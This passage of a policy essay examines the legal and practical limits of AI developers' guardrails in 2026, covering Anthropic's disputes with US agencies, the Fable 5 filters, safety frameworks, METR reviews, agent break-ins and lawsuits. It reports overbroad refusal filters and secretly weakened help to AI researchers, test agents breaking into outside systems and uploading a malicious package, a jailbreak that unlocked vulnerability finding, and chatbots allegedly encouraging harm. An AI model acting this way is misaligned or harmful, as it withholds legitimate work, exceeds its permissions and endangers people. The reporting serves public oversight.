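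The state probably has its strongest case for restricting model output when that output is instructions for making a toxin. Preventing a mass poisoning is a compelling reason, and courts sometimes uphold speech restrictions even under strict tests. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even when the advice concerned peaceful activities. A ban on expert-level help with weapons might survive too, especially if it exempted information that anyone can find in a library.

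A law that required the biology filter Anthropic first put on Claude Fable 5 would probably fail in court. The filter would block a harmless question about protein along with dangerous ones, and Anthropic's later work on a more precise filter would be good evidence that a less restrictive method existed. A company can therefore be more cautious than a state can legally require it to be. This is an advantage of private control, particularly when a developer has a dangerous model and only a crude filter.

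A law that forced models to answer would face a challenge under *Tornillo* and *Moody*. If a legislature ordered developers to have their models answer every lawful question about biology, a developer could argue that the state was making it convey material it had chosen to exclude. The developer would have a fairly good case if the courts accepted that guardrails are editorial choices.

### Can a state make a company publish its safety policy?

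SB 53 doesn't require any refusals, so a company challenging it would have to argue that the law compels speech. Governments have more freedom here, because courts usually let them require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products.

The most useful precedent for a challenger is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with each. X, formerly Twitter, sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they went beyond facts about a product and made companies state opinions on contested political subjects.

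A ruling from the same court a month earlier may be a closer parallel to SB 53. It blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. The judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions about harmful content and act as its censors. An AI safety framework also assesses risks and describes how the developer will reduce them.

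California would answer that biological weapons and stolen model weights aren't like hate speech. Companies can disagree about what counts as extremism because their politics differ, but whether a model can help make a toxin is at least partly a technical question. Some of SB 53's duties, such as describing how a developer protects unreleased models from theft, also have little to do with what a model tells the public.

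Lyons thinks disclosure mandates are more likely to face intermediate scrutiny, a gentler test under which a well-designed law has "a meaningful chance of survival". That seems right for most of SB 53. Its requirements to report incidents and basic facts about a model seem fairly safe from challenge. Requiring a developer to publish its judgment of how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe is more open to challenge, because that judgment is partly an opinion.

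If a court struck down that part of the law, companies could still publish their assessments voluntarily, but they could stop when the results became embarrassing. The townspeople might then lose some of their most useful evidence.

### Can an injured person sue?

Chatbot output can still lead to a lawsuit even if it counts as speech. Lyons gives the example of a real person suing for defamation over a chatbot's false and damaging statements about them. The First Amendment also does not protect incitement or true threats. For other claims, Lyons would ask whether the harm comes from what the chatbot communicated. He thinks it did in *Garcia*, so he would have applied strict scrutiny however the plaintiff's lawyers labelled the claim, and he doubts she could have won.

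AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if chatbot output were protected speech, most injury claims, including negligence claims, would probably fail unless the output met the demanding test for incitement to violence. This protection would be broader than the immunity in Illinois SB 3444, a bill OpenAI supported, which covered only disasters and required developers to publish a safety plan. A First Amendment defence could protect a careless developer that had harmed a single person and had not published a safety plan.

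Older cases about dangerous books suggest how the town's lawsuit might go. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable. It distinguished the book from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass.

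In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), another appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. The town's developer would deny intending this.

The developer would compare its model to the mushroom encyclopedia and add that a filter's only function is to suppress words. The townspeople would compare it to the aviation chart. Unlike a book, a capable model can look at a poisoner's failed experiment and explain what went wrong. The townspeople would have a good argument if the model had done that sort of technical work, and a much weaker one if it had repeated a paragraph from a textbook.

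The developer might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal statute under which a website generally can't be held liable as the publisher of information someone else provided. It protects Facebook, for example, when a user posts a defamatory comment. The protection doesn't cover a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. The law is unsettled, but a language model composes new sentences, so the natural reading of the statute gives its developer little help. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and the two main legislators behind the statute have taken the same view. A developer could reply that the model only reworks users' prompts and other people's text, but that argument is more convincing when the model quotes a web page than when it designs an experiment.

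Claiming First Amendment protection for content can weaken a company's claim to Section 230 immunity for it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect the platform's recommendations. An AI company that calls its model's answers its own editorial product risks a similar ruling.

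### Can the government punish a company for its limits?

Governments sometimes object that a model does too little. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude by the US military. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

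On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do any business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed about whether the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for speaking. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years, while the department gave the company a high security clearance and praised its work. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became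 public. The memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found the measures far too broad for the supposed danger, since they applied to agencies with no role in national security.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy and that exclusion from the department's supply chain was a serious penalty, according to the excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). But it found that the advocacy hadn't caused the penalty. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department acted only after Anthropic rejected a contract term that the department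 considered essential.

The timeline can't settle this disagreement, because Amodei both refused the terms and publicly criticized them in his February 26 statement. The majority pointed out that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, but that was also true of the restrictions. The complaints about the press in the memo make Lin's account more convincing to me.

The two courts also reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered the department's decision, under a 2018 supply chain law, to keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it. Lin considered a designation under another statute, the order to every agency, and the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Refusing to buy a product is much easier to justify than telling other companies to avoid its maker, and Lin accepted that the department could choose its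 own AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law may matter more to other developers than its First Amendment ruling. The law covers the risk that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On that reading, the guardrails that Barthold regards as editorial choices can help make a supplier a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the rest of the definition called for a narrower meaning, according to Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026).

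The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The limits on military use were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

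On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

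Neither court decided whether Claude's guardrails are themselves protected speech. Lin expressly left open Anthropic's claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the two restrictions. That would have been a harder test of editorial control, because forcing Anthropic to supply Claude on those terms is closer to the Florida law in *Tornillo* than refusing to buy it is.

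### A right to choose badly

This doctrine helps the sufficiency claim most by leaving developers free to be cautious. Anthropic could block nearly all biology questions while it built a better filter, a restriction that a state probably couldn't have ordered. If courts extend *Moody* to guardrails, a developer will also have some protection from a government that wants its filters removed, though that government could still stop buying from it.

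But the right to editorial control covers bad guardrails as well as good ones, so having that right doesn't show that a company's guardrails are safe. The Supreme Court made a similar point about newspapers in *Tornillo*, saying that a responsible press is desirable but that the Constitution does not require one.

A very broad free speech right could even discourage a developer from installing safeguards. In the earlier example, the filter stopped paying for itself once the developer's chance of having to compensate the town fell below 75%. A free speech defence with more than a 25% chance of success would push it below that level.

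## Observed practice: refusal filters, safety frameworks and incidents under private control

The First Amendment may protect companies' guardrails, but their use of that freedom has to be judged by what they do. The best-documented case is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### A filter that blocks too much on purpose

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has strong filters.

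The most important filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous biology or hacking. When a classifier flags something, the system passes the request to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 by August). The user may still get an answer, but from a model less useful to an attacker.

A strict classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but flags more harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", which is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), because a weak jailbreak may unlock only the harmless requests in the margin.

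The margin covered almost all of biology, so the reporter's question about protein went to a weaker model. Some users' sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*, and one person joked that Fable 5 still refused to explain how babies are made.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new version of the biology filter. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now usually get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional drug research. A separate Anthropic programme gives verified life scientists looser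 filters on some of the company's other models.

The 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new filter misses, which would matter most to the poisoned town. Anthropic reported checking that the filter still generally catches such requests, but didn't publish a rate.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also gave weaker help to people who seemed to be developing frontier AI models, at first without notifying them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. AI researchers found the passage and complained. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI's self-improvement, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it.

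The day after the release, Anthropic announced it would start telling users whenever this happened. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* but would have preferred no restriction.

Anthropic gave an engineering reason for the secrecy in a statement that Willison reprinted. It said a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with few false alarms. But a customer who unknowingly gets a worse answer has no reason to complain or try a competitor.

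The quick reversal was possible only because Anthropic had published the restriction. SB 53 had required developers to publish a new model's restrictions since January, but Anthropic had published system cards for years before that. The episode is therefore evidence that disclosure helps, whether or not a law requires it.

### The export-control directive

On June 12, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

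Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The government didn't publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so most of what is known about its grounds comes from Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the directive existed, and describes the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

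Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases.

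The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

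If Anthropic's tests were right, the government shut down a product for nearly three weeks because of something that much weaker models could also do. This supports leaving technical judgments to developers, but it is weaker evidence against laws like SB 53, which give companies published rules and time to prepare. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its statement, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

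### Did Anthropic blame the law?

Anthropic had many annoyed users in the summer of 2026, so its explanations are a reasonable test of the claim that companies want a law to point to when refusals are unpopular.

| Restriction | Reasons Anthropic gave | Law or order cited |
|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | The model could help somebody make a weapon; a broad filter allowed an earlier release | None |
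| Hacking filter at launch | Attackers would want the model's skills; a wide margin limits jailbreaks | None |
| Limits on AI development | The terms of service ban building competing models; foreign adversaries could catch up | None |
| Keeping business customers' data for 30 days | The data helps the company find and stop jailbreaks | None |
| Shutdown on June 12 | The government ordered it | Export-control directive |
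| Stricter hacking filter | It blocks the technique in the Amazon report | The same directive, as background |

Anthropic didn't cite a law for any of the four restrictions it chose for itself. It correctly said the government was responsible for the shutdown, and it criticised the order instead of using it to make its own caution look reasonable. This counts against the idea that Anthropic routinely uses the law as an excuse for its own decisions.

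The test is seriously limited, though, because no law required these filters, and the justification claim is partly about why a company might want such a law. In the post announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic admitted that the new filter would interrupt more harmless work, and later asked for industry rules to be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally". If every developer had to use a similar filter, annoyed users would have fewer alternatives and could blame Congress. But a company that only wanted its rivals to face the same burden would make the same request.

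Sceptics have more reason to question the limits on AI development. Anthropic defended them on national security grounds, but they also help enforce its ban on using its model to build competing products, and it described such bans as standard across the industry. When a restriction serves both purposes, customers can't easily tell how much the security argument matters.

### A biologist's objections

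While Fable 5 was offline, an anonymous biologist criticised Anthropic's filter in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a newsletter guest post. The biologist objected that it blocked even the simplest biology questions, but most of the post was about whether Anthropic had good enough evidence to justify the filter.

Outsiders couldn't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims. The system card listed tests such as a multiple-choice virology exam and a task on designing RNA sequences, but the biologist couldn't see the questions, the model's answers or the grading. The biologist also doubted that a high score on a multiple-choice exam showed much about whether a model was dangerous.

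The biologist couldn't check those tests, so they looked at BioMysteryBench, a set of bioinformatics problems that Anthropic had released. Within an hour they found several apparent errors. One problem asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. In another, a sample that was supposed to contain one microbe almost perfectly matched a different one. The biologist hadn't checked every problem thoroughly and acknowledged that some of these criticisms might be wrong.

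The biologist also argued that slow experiments limit progress in biology, so cleverer models won't suddenly make new weapons possible and governments could wait for evidence of harm before regulating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and the biologist feared that such comparisons would lead to rules forcing every developer to copy Fable 5's original filter.

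Anthropic justified the filter by saying that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and that its tests showed the model could give "significant uplift" to somebody developing a weapon. Somebody with bad intentions can also pose as a medical researcher, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

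Errors in a bioinformatics benchmark are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they don't show that Anthropic's weapons tests were also flawed. The argument about slow experiments is more convincing for new medicines than for poisonings, because a poisoner can use a known toxin.

The August update addressed much of the complaint about health questions and coursework. But outsiders still couldn't check whether the original filter was necessary or the new one is safe. An independent review of the tests would help both the biologist, who thinks the filters are too strict, and the people in the town, who have more reason to fear the filters are too weak.

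### What safety frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For instance, a company that wrote that it "may consider" pausing development scored lower than one that wrote that it would pause.

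Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each subject from its competitors would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more without devising new provisions.

These scores need to be read with some care. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, since AI risk management is much newer than nuclear safety. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues graded only what the frameworks promised. Amazon scored 74% for protecting its models from theft after describing its security in nearly three pages, while xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had "appropriate" standards. xAI's actual security could differ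 from what its score suggests.

They did find a few cases in which companies had not done what they promised. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish such results. Six other companies, including the French developer Mistral, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and hadn't done so.

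OpenAI's framework shows how much freedom these documents can leave a company. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted its provisions by how strongly they push people to act. They concluded that it requests tests for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but doesn't require any. The chief executive can reject the internal safety advisers' recommendations or decide without them, although a board committee oversees these decisions.

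The finding that OpenAI's framework requires nothing is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because no voluntary document can compel anyone to act. Coggins and colleagues studied the framework's text rather than how OpenAI uses it, so they don't show that the chief executive has ever overruled the advisers. OpenAI did test its o1 model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, although no American law like SB 53 required this at the time.

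SB 53 now requires OpenAI to follow its safety framework, but its chief executive could ignore the advisers' warning about a biology model without breaking the law.

Anthropic's recent documents suggest that companies promise less when someone else can enforce the promise. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues instead graded Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, the lawyer whose group had sponsored SB 1047, complained that the new framework contained no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

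In February 2026, Anthropic also replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a weaker version. Calvin pointed out that the new version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. However, the new policy also provided for public risk reports every three to six months.

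### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has checked some of these risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training.

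They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Together, these findings are worrying because safety will depend more on safeguards as models become more capable.

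Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's reasoning more than its conduct. Anthropic could have redacted their review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. That is to Anthropic's credit, though a company with that power could still block a more damaging review in future. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI graded promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

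METR got much better access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI systems will take over AI research. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

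A company that sets its own threshold and decides when its models have crossed it can easily give itself the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company had updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report. That may have been sensible, since old tests stop being useful as models improve, but the change makes an outside opinion more valuable.

METR's criticism has had some effect, even though no law required an audit. In May, METR (2026) found that the previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

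### When AI agents broke into real systems

In 2026 several AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests by the agents' developers. The best-known victim was Hugging Face. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety oversight committee, describes in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) how OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or try to seize full control. Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI realised its model was responsible.

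Anthropic found four incidents of its own and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

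Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some relevant records, and they found a fourth break-in, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic published these findings on September 9, about eight months after the January break-in.

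A regulator would have found these searches hard to carry out, and Anthropic published the results and notified the affected organisations. But Anthropic might have taken longer to find the January break-in if it hadn't been preparing for an outside review. Another incident came to light because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported it after running its own tests of Mythos 5.

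Anthropic also changed its explanation of the break-ins. According to Calvin's list of complaints in Zvi's post, it first told Congress that they were best understood as a result of the configuration mistake, not as evidence of "misaligned goals", and later backed away from this view. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

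SB 53 probably didn't require the companies to report any of these incidents, because there were no known injuries and its rule on deceptive models is narrow. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and it isn't clear how many of these tests qualify. American data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify people, so the duty would mostly have fallen on the organisations that were broken into. Much of what the public knows about the break-ins therefore comes from companies that probably had no legal duty to disclose them.

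In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president described the break-ins to a Senate subcommittee as part of an industry-wide pattern. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. This was probably expensive, and no law required it. But Cotra argues that outsiders can't yet judge whether such measures are enough, partly because there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may also do well on safety tests because its training taught it to pass them.

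### What companies do well, and what they miss

Companies adopted many safeguards before any law required them. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, nearly two years before Newsom signed SB 53. In October 2025, Anthropic released a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, along with a review by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was described in its text as practice for obligations that the company's policy might impose later. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of rogue AI agents, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

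Amodei has cited Anthropic's aggressive biology filter and its decision to delay Mythos as evidence that the company puts safety ahead of profit, and Zvi agrees that its voluntary measures came at a substantial cost. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its hacking safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

It is harder to know what the companies would have done without government interest. Many of the frameworks followed promises made at the Seoul summit, and Coggins and colleagues note that self-regulation may be an attempt to avoid outside regulation. Even so, companies could clearly act before legislators did.

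Companies can also fix mistakes quickly. Anthropic took one day to end the secrecy around its limits on AI research, less than three weeks to block the technique in the Amazon report, and about two months to replace the biology filter. A legislature could hardly have amended a statute that quickly.

But those mistakes had angered customers or a government. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it had missed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It had to revise its earlier, more favourable assessment of the risk. The January break-in also went unnoticed for about seven months.

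Harmful requests that a filter lets through are harder to spot than harmless ones it blocks. A poisoner whose request gets through won't complain to customer support, and the intended victims can't, because they don't know about the gap. Customers therefore put much more pressure on companies to fix filters that block too much than to fix those that block too little.

A law might not have solved this problem. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in 2026, argued that companies aren't nearly careful enough and that the problem goes deeper than specific rules or new laws. Zvi agreed in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that a company determined to get round the rules will find a way, though he thinks laws still matter. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 might have caught the classifier gap sooner, but only if the auditor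 had tested the classifier instead of just confirming that Anthropic had one.

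## Lawsuits and insurance: how much liability pressure companies face

Customers seldom complain when a model helps with something it should have refused, but injured people and their families have begun to sue. If companies back safety laws to escape these lawsuits, we would expect the lawsuits to be costly enough to worry them and the laws to offer some protection from them.

### Counting the cases

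On November 7, 2025, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed 13 American product liability suits against AI companies in its *tort case tracker*. Eight were against OpenAI, including seven filed the day before, and five were against Character.AI and Google. The tracker also listed six defamation suits, against Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no suits of either kind against Anthropic.

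By mid-November 2026, plaintiffs had filed at least 67 suits against OpenAI over the safety or honesty of its products, and the true figure is probably higher. The largest group concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Victims and their families filed seven complaints in April and 30 more in September, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes cases that one San Francisco court is now handling together. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 more complaints over two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general.

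| Who is suing OpenAI | Suits | Alleged harm | Main legal theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and families in the San Francisco group | 12 | Suicides, delusions, other psychological harm | Defective design, negligence, consumer fraud |
| Tumbler Ridge victims | 37 | Deaths and injuries in a shooting | Negligence, aiding and abetting, product liability |
| Florida and eight other states | 9 | False safety claims, harm to children | Consumer protection law |
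| Private plaintiffs in October 2026 | 6 | Includes a poisoning plan, a death after stopping medication, and collection of children's data | Product liability, privacy |
| Families in two other cases | 2 | A murder-suicide and a university shooting | Mostly defective design |
| Nonprofit groups | 1 | Future catastrophe | Unfair business practices |

More than half of these suits concern one shooting, so the total overstates the number of separate incidents. Other developers face far fewer suits. Google, for example, faces claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence in a suit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas.

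Unlike the families, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, so they can focus on what the company told the public rather than prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status, the age rating it claimed for its app, and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. No AI safety statute had required that pledge, but the states can still use it against the company. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

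### Settlements without a verdict

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies went furthest. She sued in October 2024, agreed to settle in January 2026 and permanently dropped the case in October 2026.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, three days before Garcia dropped her case. Later claimants may therefore have trouble collecting what the company owes them, even though it hasn't caused a catastrophe. They include Kentucky, which in January became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

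Plaintiffs have had more success against social media companies. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars in damages. On June 9, 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. The judge reasoned that the harm came from the apps' design, regardless of what users had posted. Lawyers suing AI companies are making the same argument, partly to avoid free speech defences. Meta expects to win on appeal, so the verdict is not yet a reliable guide.

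### What the families have to prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm the law compensates. Three of the suits against OpenAI have difficulty meeting different parts of this test.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI that August, claiming that his death was a "predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Nolo's *Can AI Companies Be Held Liable for User Suicide*. Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI because it had flagged the alleged shooter's account eight months before the attack without telling the police. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan to stop taking her seizure medication.

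Duty is easiest to establish for Raine and Wan because they used the product. But OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If judges accept that description, the families could lose their product liability claims, because product liability traditionally covers products, not services, but they would still have their negligence claims.

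The people shot in Tumbler Ridge weren't OpenAI's customers, and American law usually imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California made an exception in 1976 for therapists whose patients threaten a particular person, and the victims' lawyers could argue that a company reviewing a user's violent conversations is in a similar position. But OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia is a better place to hear them, so a California judge may never decide the question.

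The estate of Suzanne Adams could get an answer sooner. Her son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's estate sue separately, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge noted that ChatGPT's role in the mother's death might differ from its role in the son's. Adams is in much the same legal position as the people in the poisoned town, since another person's use of a model allegedly led to her death.

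The plaintiffs rely heavily on OpenAI's own records and rules to prove a breach. The Tumbler Ridge victims allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that public relations had played any part. If the case goes ahead, internal messages could settle this dispute fairly quickly.

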